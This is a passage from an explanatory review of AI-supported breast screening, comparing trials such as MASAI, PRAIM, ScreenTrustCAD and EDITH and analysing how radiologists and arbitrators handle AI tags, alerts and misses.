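The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, put a similar arrangement into routine use. One radiologist read the examinations the AI classified as likely normal, and two read the rest with AI support. The table compares the Danish programme with MASAI and with AI-STREAM, a study in Korea's national screening programme. The Danish figures come from the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* and the Korean ones from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

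| | MASAI | Capital Region | AI-STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Random allocation | Before and after AI | Same women, with and without AI |
| Readers without AI | Two | Two | One |
| Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | 5.0 and 6.4 | 7.0 and 8.2 | 5.01 and 5.70 |
| False alarms or recalls | False alarms about 1.5% in both groups | False alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% | No significant change in recalls |
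| Human readings | 44% fewer | 33.5% fewer | None saved |

Using one reader instead of two halves the readings for an examination, so a saving of 33.5% means that about two thirds of Danish examinations had a single reader. The region was more cautious about single reading than MASAI, where the share was about nine in ten. Even so, false alarms fell by almost a third in the Danish region but did not fall in MASAI.

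One possible reason is that Danish radiologists became more willing to clear women with low scores. If so, they may also have cleared some women who had cancer, although the rise in detection suggests that they found more additional cancers than they missed. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as changes in staff or in which women attended. The Danish results are good evidence that a busy service can run this arrangement, but weaker evidence than MASAI's about what the AI itself changed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that detection also rose in PRAIM, a German study that did not allocate women at random either.

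AI-STREAM is most relevant to countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram. It compared one radiologist with AI to one without it, and detection was 13.8% higher with AI, which is about 7 more cancers for every 10,000 women. The AI saved no readings, so the study doesn't show whether a European programme could manage with one radiologist. MASAI, by contrast, compared reading with AI, mostly by one radiologist, to reading by two.

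Averaging these results would hide that difference. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled MASAI, AI-STREAM and ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. The pooled detection ratio was 1.13 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55), but the review advises against using this figure because the three trials addressed different questions.

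The idea that one reader with software could match two readers is older than modern AI. In the CADET II trial, Gilbert and colleagues (2008) tested computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Their paper, *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, covers 31,057 women at three English centres. Most of the women had their mammograms read both by two readers and by one reader with the software. Of 227 cancers, double reading found 199 and a single reader with the software found 198.

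However, the single reader recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% under double reading. That is 5 more recalls per 1,000 women, a substantial burden in a programme that screens about two million a year. English screening still uses two human readers. CADET II is a reason to examine recalls as closely as detection when considering whether to drop a reader.

### Two simulated alternatives

The trials tested only a few of the possible reading rules. Researchers can test others on old screening records that include each reader's decision and whether the woman turned out to have cancer.

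*Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* (2023) simulated a rule in which the AI counts as the second reader only if it agrees with the first. If they disagree, a second person reads the mammogram and the programme continues as in ordinary double reading. The AI agreed with the first reader in 245,395 of 280,594 examinations from seven sites in two countries, so the rule would have removed 87% of second human readings. That is 44% of all readings, the same reduction as in MASAI.

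The AI and the first reader disagreed on the remaining 35,199 examinations. If the AI had replaced the second reader, all of these would have gone to arbitration. Under the supporting-reader rule, a second person read them first, and only 5,056 then needed arbitration. Since arbitration often takes two or more people, the rule could save a good deal of expert time.

In the other 30,143 disputed examinations, the two human readers evidently agreed with each other, so the AI's opinion had no further effect. Many of these must have been AI false alarms that the second reader was right to dismiss. But if the AI flagged a cancer that neither person saw, the woman would not be recalled and no arbitrator would look at her images. The rule can therefore perform as well as double reading, but it removes most of the chance of finding cancers that only the AI detects.

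People correct an AI miss only if the first reader flags the woman and someone else then agrees, as when AI simply replaces the second reader. The rule that de Vries and colleagues modelled in GEMINI is stricter about false alarms because it doesn't let the AI confirm a recall.

In the simulation, the supporting-reader rule was at least as good as human double reading on every screening measure. The simulation used opinions that second readers had given during normal work, when most of their cases were undisputed. In practice, second readers would see only disputed cases and would know it. They might search harder, or they might become used to dismissing the AI's false alarms. The researchers call for studies of this effect.

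The Australian BRAIx project tried to include such an effect in its simulations. In *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction*, Frazer and colleagues (2024) used screening records from Victoria to compare five ways of adding AI. Two of them improved on the existing programme. One replaced the second reader with AI, and the other used AI as a filter that decided the cases it was most confident about and left the rest to people. The two pathways raised sensitivity by 1.9–2.5% and reduced human readings by 48–81%. The largest reduction must come from the filter, because replacing one of two readers cannot remove more than half of the readings.

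Frazer and colleagues then modelled automation bias, in which readers are swayed by the AI. The bias made results worse where several people read each examination, but better where one person read alone. This is probably because their AI was more accurate than a typical single reader, so a lone reader who follows it more often will usually improve. Several readers together outperform the AI partly because they make different mistakes, and they lose some of that advantage if they all follow the AI more often.

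Given this result, protecting readers from the AI's influence may not always be best. In a programme with one reader, some influence may improve detection overall, even though the reader catches fewer of the cancers the AI misses. But if a programme pays for two readers to get two opinions, the same influence wastes part of the second reader's work. The size of the effect in these simulations depends on how often the researchers assumed readers would change their minds, which they could not observe in old records.

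The filter is one of the designs in which AI clears low-risk examinations alone. Yao and Chae (2026) discuss a Norwegian simulation of such a design in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. Using 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, Moshina and colleagues estimated that sending only the high-risk ones to radiologists would cut human readings by about 70% while missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. That percentage covers only cancers that radiologists had already found. The Spanish trial summarised by the Institut national du cancer tested the same idea on current patients. Nobody reads the cleared examinations in either design, so safety depends on how few cancers the AI clears.

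### EDITH

A British trial called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will compare two of these designs directly with ordinary double reading. It began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, according to Zhang's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). About 30 sites will take part. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports a budget of £10 million and nearly 700,000 women over three years. Fiona Gilbert, who led CADET II, is one of the trial's leaders.

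The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), plans for 660,000 women in three equal groups:

- In the control group, two people read each mammogram.
- In the replacement group, one person reads first and the AI acts as the second reader.
- In the sorting group, the AI scores the mammogram first. One person reads it if the score is low and two if it is high, and they can see the AI's decision. Examinations with very high scores always go to arbitration.

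People arbitrate disagreements in all three groups. The researchers randomise clinic days instead of individual women, and they randomly assign one AI system to each centre. If the AI cannot read a woman's mammogram, two people read it, but she still counts in her original group, so the results will reflect what a service could expect in practice, including when the AI doesn't work.

EDITH has two primary outcomes, cancer detection and recalls. The researchers are looking for a difference of at least 1 cancer detected per 1,000 women, which they chose to match MASAI, and will accept no more than 2 additional recalls per 1,000. The software in CADET II would have exceeded that limit, with 5 additional recalls per 1,000.

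Interval cancers are a secondary outcome, and the first results will come before the researchers have counted them. If recruitment takes three years, the last women recruited will complete their three years of follow-up in late 2032. By then, services may be using newer AI systems, as the two software versions in the Norwegian study suggest.

EDITH has a reasonable chance of showing whether AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers, because each group will have about 220,000 women, four times as many as in MASAI. If interval cancers occurred at MASAI's rates and the ratio between the groups were again 0.88, the confidence interval would run from about 0.76 to 1.02, ignoring the effect of randomising by clinic day. The estimate should be more precise than this because British women wait three years between screens, so more interval cancers should occur.

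It could also provide the best estimate so far of how often people catch AI misses. In the replacement group, a person reads each mammogram before the AI does, so the records should contain an opinion that the AI could not have influenced. If the AI misses 0.8 cancers per 1,000 screens, this group would include about 176 misses, enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about 7 percentage points. However, that estimate would be an average across several AI systems, and a figure for any one system would be less precise.

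The registry includes the arbitration rate and "reader behaviour and performance" among the outcomes, but not a catch rate. The researchers will study reader behaviour and performance in relation to the AI system and its threshold, the length of each reading batch, time on task, and readers' experience. A service that joins the trial could ask whether they also plan to calculate a catch rate.

According to the University of Warwick's *Information for the public*, each centre first goes through a short phase in which two people read as usual but may also consider the AI's result. This lets staff check the system and get used to it. Readers will therefore enter the trial with some experience of when the AI tends to be wrong, which readers in a service that skipped this phase would lack.

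The Royal College of Radiologists, Britain's professional body for radiologists, welcomes the trial but has reservations. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, its statement on the start of recruitment, the College warns that AI will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. MyJoyOnline reported the College's estimate that the NHS had 30% fewer radiologists than it needed. When the government announced the trial's funding, the College's president at the time, Katharine Halliday, said that AI "also carries major risks" and that expert clinical oversight would be essential, according to the College's *RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH*.

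That shortage affects the human check as well as the waiting lists, because every design in EDITH still needs a person to read each mammogram and experienced people to arbitrate. If managers treat the saved readings as a reason to train fewer radiologists, they may later lack people to catch the AI's errors.

### What speaks for each design

**Sorting cases into single and double reading** has the strongest evidence, because MASAI is a completed randomised trial with interval cancers as its primary outcome. It suits a programme that has experienced radiologists and wants to reduce their workload soon. The programme should record every score and every reader's decision from the first day, so that it can tell whether single readers are catching the cancers the AI scored low. Starting with a lower threshold for double reading, as the Danish region did, saves less work but leaves fewer cancers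 for one radiologist to catch alone.

**Replacing the second reader** is more attractive if the programme wants an independent human opinion that it can measure. The disadvantage is the amount of arbitration, which 13% of examinations would have needed in the supporting-reader simulation. Arbitrators can also discard correct AI findings.

**Using AI as a supporting reader** relieves much of that burden and saves about as many readings as sorting does. It suits a programme that is satisfied with its current detection rate and short of people to arbitrate. It is a poor fit for one that hopes AI will find cancers its readers miss, because two people can overrule the AI without discussion. The evidence is also weaker, since simulations can't establish how second readers would behave if every case on their list were disputed.

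Adding AI to a single reader makes sense where double reading never existed, as in Korea. It improves detection but does not ease a shortage of radiologists.

Letting AI clear low-risk examinations saves the most work, but it removes the human check where its effect is hardest to measure. A programme could first have one person read those examinations long enough to learn how many cancers that person finds. If there are very few, the reader's time may be more useful elsewhere.

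## Reading mammograms that the AI has called normal

In PRAIM, the German study that let radiologists choose when to use AI, two radiologists still read every mammogram, but they could often see beforehand that the AI had classified it as clearly normal.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, both readers and a head radiologist discuss it at a consensus conference, the German form of arbitration, and decide whether to recall the woman.

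### How the software worked

The software, made by Vara, put a "normal" tag on the least suspicious mammograms, about 57% of the total. The tag appeared in the worklist before anyone opened the images. The software also prepared an alert for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these mammograms without help, and the alert appeared only if they called the mammogram normal. It marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could then change their decision or keep it. The remaining mammograms got neither a tag nor an alert.

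Radiologists therefore saw the tag before they looked at the mammogram and saw the alert only after they had made a decision. The PRAIM researchers argue that the alert's timing limits automation bias. They also acknowledge that the tag "may exploit automation bias", which could help by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. The same bias could also make them less likely to notice a cancer that the AI had missed.

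For each mammogram, radiologists chose between Vara's viewing software and their usual viewer. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers filed the report in Vara's viewer. The other 201,079 women formed the control group.

This freedom caused a problem the researchers had not expected. Some radiologists read the tagged mammograms in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual one for the rest, partly because it could enlarge all four images at once. The AI group therefore had more easy cases, with 59.4% of its mammograms tagged, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

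The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%. To correct for the radiologists' choices, the researchers gave most weight to mammograms that were similarly likely to be in either group, given who read them and whether they had a tag. The corrected rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a gain of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was higher with AI before the correction (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000) but slightly lower after it (37.4 against 38.3). Other statistical methods gave similar results, so the correction is probably sound, but the main findings depend on it. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which in some women would never cause harm.

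### Cancers among the tagged mammograms

The AI also scored the control group's mammograms, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Tagged mammograms | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Woman recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Biopsy before any surgery | 82 | 86 |
| Cancer found | 20 | 25 |
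| Cancers per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists found 20 cancers among the AI group's mammograms tagged normal, but would have found 36 at the control group's rate. They may have looked less carefully once they had seen the tag. The prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare, could also add to the missed cancers, because cancers are so rare in these mammograms.

The reading times are consistent with this. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram, 30 seconds on one with neither tag nor alert, and 99 seconds on one with an alert. But the researchers could time only the AI group, so they couldn't tell how long radiologists spend on similar mammograms without a tag. Images that are clearly normal are quicker to read anyway. Vara's viewer also offered a list of only the tagged mammograms, designed for reading them quickly one after another.

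The conference and recall figures fit less well with the idea that the tag made radiologists careless. Careless radiologists should have sent fewer women to consensus conferences, but the share was almost the same in both groups, and the AI group recalled slightly more. The gap appears only after recall, in biopsies and cancers. Perhaps the AI group's radiologists recalled enough women but not the right ones, or perhaps there were fewer cancers to find. These radiologists also recalled more of the women without a tag (9.2% against 7.0%), partly because of the alerts. They may have been readier to recall in general, in which case the tag could still have made them recall fewer of the tagged women than they otherwise would have.

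Chance could account for much of the difference too. The ratio of the two cancer rates is 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.31 to 1.00. Radiologists who noticed something on a tagged mammogram may also have moved to their usual viewer to study it, and any cancer they found could then have been counted in the control group. The study does not report how often this happened.

Other features of the study would hide a real effect. Some radiologists in the control group may have seen the tag in the worklist before they switched viewers. In more than half of the AI group, only one of the two readers used Vara's viewer.

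The most important missing number is how many cancers nobody found. The researchers waited at least 200 days after each screen, long enough to confirm the cancers that screening detected but too short to count interval cancers. Radiologists caught two thirds of the visible cancers in the AI group's tagged mammograms if there were 30, but only a fifth if there were 100. The researchers planned to follow the women for two to three years, and the last mammograms were taken in February 2023, so cancer registries should by now have most of the data needed.

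### What radiologists did with the alerts

In the AI group, 3,959 mammograms were suspicious enough for an alert, but radiologists saw only 2,233 of the alerts. An alert stayed hidden if the radiologist had already called the mammogram suspicious or was using another viewer. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts they saw (48%), which led to 541 recalls. Of these recalls, 204 (38%) ended in a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group.

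The PRAIM researchers write that screening would have missed these 204 cancers without the alerts. But a cancer would have been missed only if the other radiologist had also cleared the woman, because one suspicious reading is enough for a consensus conference. Ductal carcinoma in situ made up 30% of the 204, compared with 19% of the AI group's other cancers, so the alerts may also have added some overdiagnosis. Still, the 204 far outnumber the 16 cancers that the AI group would have missed if the tag explained the whole gap in the table.

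Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and the study could not establish how many of those women had cancer. If 2% did, radiologists would have dismissed about 23 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, more than the 20 they found by reading all the tagged mammograms. A programme with limited time for follow-up should check the rejected alerts first, because there are far fewer of them than tagged mammograms and cancer is probably much more common among them.

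### Which cancers the AI misses

The cancers that AI misses and people find tend to be small. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which AI and human screening had disagreed. Those that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed. The 14 radiologists who reviewed the images often described the cancers as hard to see or having indistinct edges.

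Small cancers are difficult for people too. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers dismissed 13 correct AI findings. These were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, and their median size was 11 mm. A person checking mammograms that the AI has tagged as normal is therefore looking for the kind of cancer that people sometimes dismiss even after the AI has flagged it.

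*AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* (Yee) describes a further analysis of AI-STREAM, the Korean study. The AI missed 15 of 148 cancers, more often in women with dense breasts. Radiologists caught 12 of the 15 (80%), but with so few cancers the confidence interval is wide, from about 55% to 93%. The researchers followed the women for only a year, so the true catch rate may be lower. The AI found 5 cancers that the radiologists had missed.

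The Korean researchers suggest that the AI missed more because, unlike a radiologist, it did not compare the images with earlier mammograms. This may not be the main reason, since giving the AI the earlier images did not significantly improve its accuracy in the Norwegian tomosynthesis study that Yao and Chae discuss.

Radiologists and AI sometimes miss the same visible cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewers judged that radiologists had missed 8 interval cancers. The AI had marked the right spot in 5 of them. Neither the original readers nor the AI had correctly identified the other 3, so ordinary double reading with AI as one of the two readers would probably have missed them too.

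The harm from missing a small cancer depends partly on how soon the woman is next screened. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) describes research at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which the cancers that the AI missed were usually small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The researchers concluded that radiologists can probably trust a low-risk result in annual screening. The same cancer would have much longer to grow in programmes that screen every two or three years.

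### Whether anyone should read them

The PRAIM researchers calculated what would have happened if every mammogram the AI tagged as normal had been counted as normal without anyone reading it. Cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6% higher. The recall rate would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer mammograms to read.

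The reading times strengthen the case for no longer reading tagged mammograms. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged mammogram and 67 seconds on any other. If both readers took that long, they spent about 170 hours on tagged mammograms for each cancer they found there, compared with less than two and a half hours per cancer among the rest. They also recalled 94 healthy women for each cancer found among the tagged mammograms. But because tagged mammograms are quicker to read, skipping them would save only a little over 40% of the reading time.

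According to Inside Precision Medicine, PRAIM co-author Alexander Katalinic said it should be possible to replace at least one of the two readers with AI, though perhaps only for mammograms tagged as normal. Vara's own summary of the study, *PRAIM*, goes further and describes leaving these mammograms unread as "a practical path forward" for programmes that lack radiologists. Vara sells the software, and its chief technology officer co-authored the study.

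The calculation counts only the cancers that radiologists found under PRAIM's conditions, often when they could see the tag. If the tag made them less careful, a more careful reading would have found more. The 20 cancers are 1.2% of all those found in the AI group, compared with 2.1% for the 25 in the control group.

The Spanish trial in Córdoba, which let AI clear low-risk examinations, gives a better idea of what unaided readers find. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the researchers also used ordinary double reading on the same 31,301 women. The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, but the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. Both increases came from ordinary mammography, with no significant change in tomosynthesis.

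That double reading revealed some of the cancers that the AI had wrongly cleared. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, reports 11 of them. That is about 6% of the cancers that double reading found, a much larger share than in PRAIM.

The next table compares these results with those of the Californian study and the two Norwegian ones. The shares are not strictly comparable, since the studies used different software and did not all count cancers the same way.

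| Study | Examinations the AI would clear | Known cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, AI group | 59% | 1.2% |
| PRAIM, control group | 53% | 2.1% |
| Norway, mammography | 70% | 1.8% |
| Norway, tomosynthesis | About 70% | 2.7% |
| Córdoba | 64% | About 6% |
| California, mammography | 58% | 6% |
| California, tomosynthesis | 68% | 11% |

A programme therefore can't assume that leaving mammograms unread would do as little harm as PRAIM's calculation suggests. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared women who don't have cancer, is little help. It was at least 99.8% in the Californian study, but software that called every mammogram normal would reach about 99.4% at PRAIM's overall detection rate. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, write that it is still unclear how to choose the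 threshold for leaving mammograms unread. They used 114,229 mammograms to develop a way of comparing thresholds on several measures, including the reduction in caseload.

Continued reading might also show if the AI gets worse. During PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and the underlying AI models three times. But at PRAIM's rates, a site that screens 20,000 women a year would find only one to three cancers among its tagged mammograms. Even if the AI's misses doubled, that site could not distinguish the change from chance. Many sites would have to pool their results to detect it.

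The legal position differs between products. Vara's European clearance covers reporting mammograms without a human reader, whereas ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate does. G-BA (2025), the committee that decides what Germany's statutory health insurance covers, described adding automated AI to double reading as increasingly important, but this is a much smaller step than removing both readers.

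Keeping one reader is a compromise between these positions. In Córdoba, 10 of the 11 cancers that the AI wrongly cleared had each been spotted by only one of the two radiologists, so a single radiologist would have found about 6 of the 11 on average. A French study tested a similar approach, in which AI decided which mammograms needed a second reading. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, the AI rated 76.6% of examinations as low risk, and only 1 of 12 additional cancers was in that group. The researchers still described a "small but measurable risk of missed cancers".

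Having two radiologists read every mammogram tagged normal is hard to justify in a programme with results like PRAIM's. Moving to one radiologist is a reasonable first step, but the programme should not remove the last reader until it knows from interval cancers what the AI and the radiologists both missed. In the meantime, it should hide the tag on a random sample of low-scoring mammograms and mix them into the ordinary worklist, so it can compare what radiologists find with and without the tag. At PRAIM's rates, a sample of 50,000 would yield only about 6 to 12 cancers, so several sites would have to combine their samples.

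## Settling disagreements between a human reader and the AI

When a radiologist and the AI disagree, arbitration acts as a filter that removes many false alarms but also some true findings.

Even before AI, arbitrators cleared some women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. In Norway's screening programme, two radiologists score each breast from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either sends the woman to arbitration. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women. Arbitrators discussed about 50,000 of them and cleared 30,242. Within two years, 117 of the cleared women had an interval cancer, a rate of 3.9 per 1,000, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 among women whom both radiologists had called normal. Another 277 of the cleared women had a cancer detected at the next screening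 round. The study counted women, not suspicious spots, so some of these cancers may not have been at the spot the arbitrators discussed.

Arbitrators also vary in how strict they are, though the figures here all come from decisions that didn't involve AI. When only one of two radiologists flagged a woman, the Norwegian arbitrators recalled her 25% of the time. The rate was 27% for 5,635 disagreements in the Coventry area of England (Garnett, 2011, *Arbitration cancers*) and 38% for 815 disagreements in Northern Ireland (Robinson and Johnston, 2024, *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*).

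### Who flagged the mammogram: ScreenTrustCAD

ScreenTrustCAD took place at the Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system made by Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without knowing the others' opinions. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her images and could see the AI's score and markings. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

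*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports that one radiologist plus AI led to 261 cancer diagnoses, compared with 250 for two radiologists. The ratio was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), well within the trial's non-inferiority margin, which allowed up to 15% fewer cancers. Two radiologists plus AI led to 269. One radiologist plus AI flagged 21% more women than two radiologists did, but recalls were 4% lower because arbitrators dismissed so many of these flags.

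*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis of 54,991 women by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, shows how arbitrators treated flags from different readers.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers | Positive predictive value of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
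| Both radiologists but not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% |

Arbitrators recalled a woman about three times as often when one radiologist had flagged her as when only the AI had. But the women they recalled after an AI flag were over six times as likely to have cancer as those they recalled after a radiologist's flag. In *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, Murphy takes this as a sign that radiologists trust each other more than they trust AI. These figures alone don't show that the arbitrators dismissed many cancers the AI had found.

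The predictive values do not show that, because they describe only the women whom arbitrators recalled, and a stricter panel gets a higher predictive value from the same flags. Nobody examined the other 1,800 women with an AI-only flag. The predictive value could be 22% even if none of those women had cancer, since the arbitrators may have picked out the 86 most suspicious cases. If they had instead recalled 14.2% of the AI-only flags, as they did for a single radiologist's flags, they would have recalled 268 women. The predictive value would then have been 7% if none of the additional 182 women had cancer.

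Arbitrators also had different evidence depending on who had flagged the woman. Two radiologists had already cleared a woman flagged only by the AI, while only one had cleared a woman flagged by a single radiologist. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing about the two negative readings "nudged" arbitrators towards clearing the woman. If so, the trial underestimates what AI would find in a programme where it replaced a reader, because only one person would have cleared her. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, the researchers also acknowledge that the AI may have flagged subtler signs. To isolate the effect of distrust, a study would have to show arbitrators the same images and change only who they were told had flagged them.

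Weaker evidence suggests that arbitrators undervalued the AI's flags. Among all flagged women, not just those recalled, at least 1.0% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with at least 0.5% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Chance could explain this difference (p ≈ 0.06).

The table also shows that arbitrators recalled 623 women whom the AI had marked normal, and 18 of them had cancer. For each cancer the AI had missed, they therefore recalled about 34 healthy women. If arbitrators had given more weight to the AI's "normal" result, they would have spared many of these women a recall but probably missed some of the 18 cancers.

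### Three years of follow-up in London

Warren and colleagues knew which of 45,602 women in London had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months of screening, follow-up that ScreenTrustCAD lacked. They combined the first reader's original opinion with either the second reader's original opinion or the AI's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration under each centre's rules. The readers had watched a ten-minute video about the AI and seen 100 training cases with its decisions and the correct answers. Only one had used AI before.

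After arbitration, the two arrangements performed about equally well. With AI, sensitivity was 49.2% and specificity was 96.8%. With two human readers, sensitivity was 48.0% and specificity was 96.5%. Before arbitration, the AI arrangement's specificity was much lower, at 88.2%, but it had flagged many more of the cancers that came to light later. The table gives the number of women with cancer whom at least one reader flagged, and how many of them arbitrators then recalled. These counts were calculated from the published percentages.

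| When the cancer was found | Women | Two people: flagged, then recalled | One person and AI: flagged, then recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 352 | 352, then 326 | 349, then 325 |
| Between screens (interval cancer) | 136 | 21, then 8 | 44 (32.4%), then 12 (8.8%) |
| At the next screen | 235 | 30, then 13 | 80 (34.0%), then 19 (8.1%) |

A human reader paired with AI as the second reader flagged 124 of the interval and next-round cancers, while two human readers flagged 51. After arbitration, 31 and 21 of these remained flagged. AI could therefore have led to many earlier diagnoses, but arbitration removed most of that advantage.

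Arbitrators also dismissed most of these later cancers when only people had flagged them, upholding the flag in 21 of 51 cases (41%), compared with 31 of 124 (25%) with AI. Some of the losses reflect ordinary disagreement between arbitrators. Even with two human readers, the study's arbitrators cleared 26 women whom the original programme had recalled and diagnosed with cancer.

The published figures are detailed enough to work out all three error-correction rates:

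- **AI false alarms:** arbitrators cleared 2,307 of 3,124 healthy women whom the AI had flagged, a catch rate of 74%.
- **Mistaken overruling:** the AI flagged 437 of the 723 women with cancer, and arbitrators cleared 93 of them (21%). The rate was only 4% for cancers found at the original screen (13 of 332) but 76% for those found later (80 of 105).
- **AI misses:** the AI missed 20 of the cancers found at the original screen. The first reader flagged 17 of these, but arbitrators recalled only 6, a catch rate of 30%. If later cancers also count, the catch rate is 4% (12 of 286).

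The catch rate for AI misses is based on only 20 cancers. The first reader noticed most of the cancers that the AI had missed, but arbitrators then sided with the AI in 11 of 17 cases. The absence of AI marks on the images may have influenced the arbitrators, or the cancers may have been hard to see. The study's data don't establish which explanation is correct. In either case, a service that measured only how often its first readers flag AI misses would greatly overestimate how many it corrects.

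Recalling every woman the AI flagged would have found 437 cancers, compared with 356 after human arbitration, but with about 3,100 false alarms instead of 1,400. Arbitration only slightly reduced detection of cancers found at the original screen, from 332 to 325. The case against it therefore depends on how much it matters that it discarded cancers that were found later.

### The 93 correct flags that arbitrators overruled

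Arbitrators cleared 93 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged. Of these women, 13 had a cancer that the original programme had found, 28 had an interval cancer and 52 had a next-round cancer. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026), who both work for the system's developer, Google, describe all 93 decisions as mistakes by the arbitrators and call for research on building trust in AI and explaining its results. But greater trust would not have helped in many of these cases, because the AI had marked the wrong place.

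Experts who had not taken part in the study knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women:

- In 36, the AI had not marked the cancer correctly.
- In 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer but also other places.
- In 4 women with more than one cancer, it had marked one cancer and not another.

The study counts a flag as correct even if the AI marked a harmless spot in a woman who had cancer elsewhere. Arbitrators who judged that spot harmless were right about it. Recalling the woman might still have led to a diagnosis, but the clinic might also have examined the marked spot, found nothing and sent her home. A fairer count of mistaken overrulings would therefore include only the 48 women in whom the AI had marked at least one cancer.

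Misplaced marks are common in other studies of interval cancers too. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the AI marked the right place in 16 of 46 cancers and the wrong place in 11. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, an American study, the AI marked only three of the ten interval cancers in women to whom it had given an intermediate or elevated score. In ScreenTrustCAD, by contrast, the AI marked the right place in all 19 cancers that it alone had flagged. But arbitrators had found those flags convincing enough to recall the women, so the marks were probably unusually good.

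False marks may also have distracted the London arbitrators. The 93 women whose cases were overruled averaged 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. An arbitrator who has dismissed one or two marks as harmless may dismiss the next more easily.

Earlier mammograms gave arbitrators information that the AI did not use. They were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all the cases that arbitrators reviewed with AI. Among cases with earlier mammograms, arbitrators said the images had changed the decision in 66% of those from the group of 93 and 60% overall. A spot that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, so a lack of change is a sensible reason to overrule the AI. But some cancers grow slowly enough to look unchanged, and arbitrators who rely heavily on earlier images will tend to miss them.

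In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it flagged too many calcifications (specks of calcium, which are often harmless), and twelve thought it was unreliable for women with earlier images. The developer could address these complaints by changing the system. Simply encouraging arbitrators to accept more AI flags would also make them recall more healthy women. The arbitrators cleared about 25 healthy women for each of the 93 cancers they missed, or nearly 50 for each of the 48 that the AI had marked correctly.

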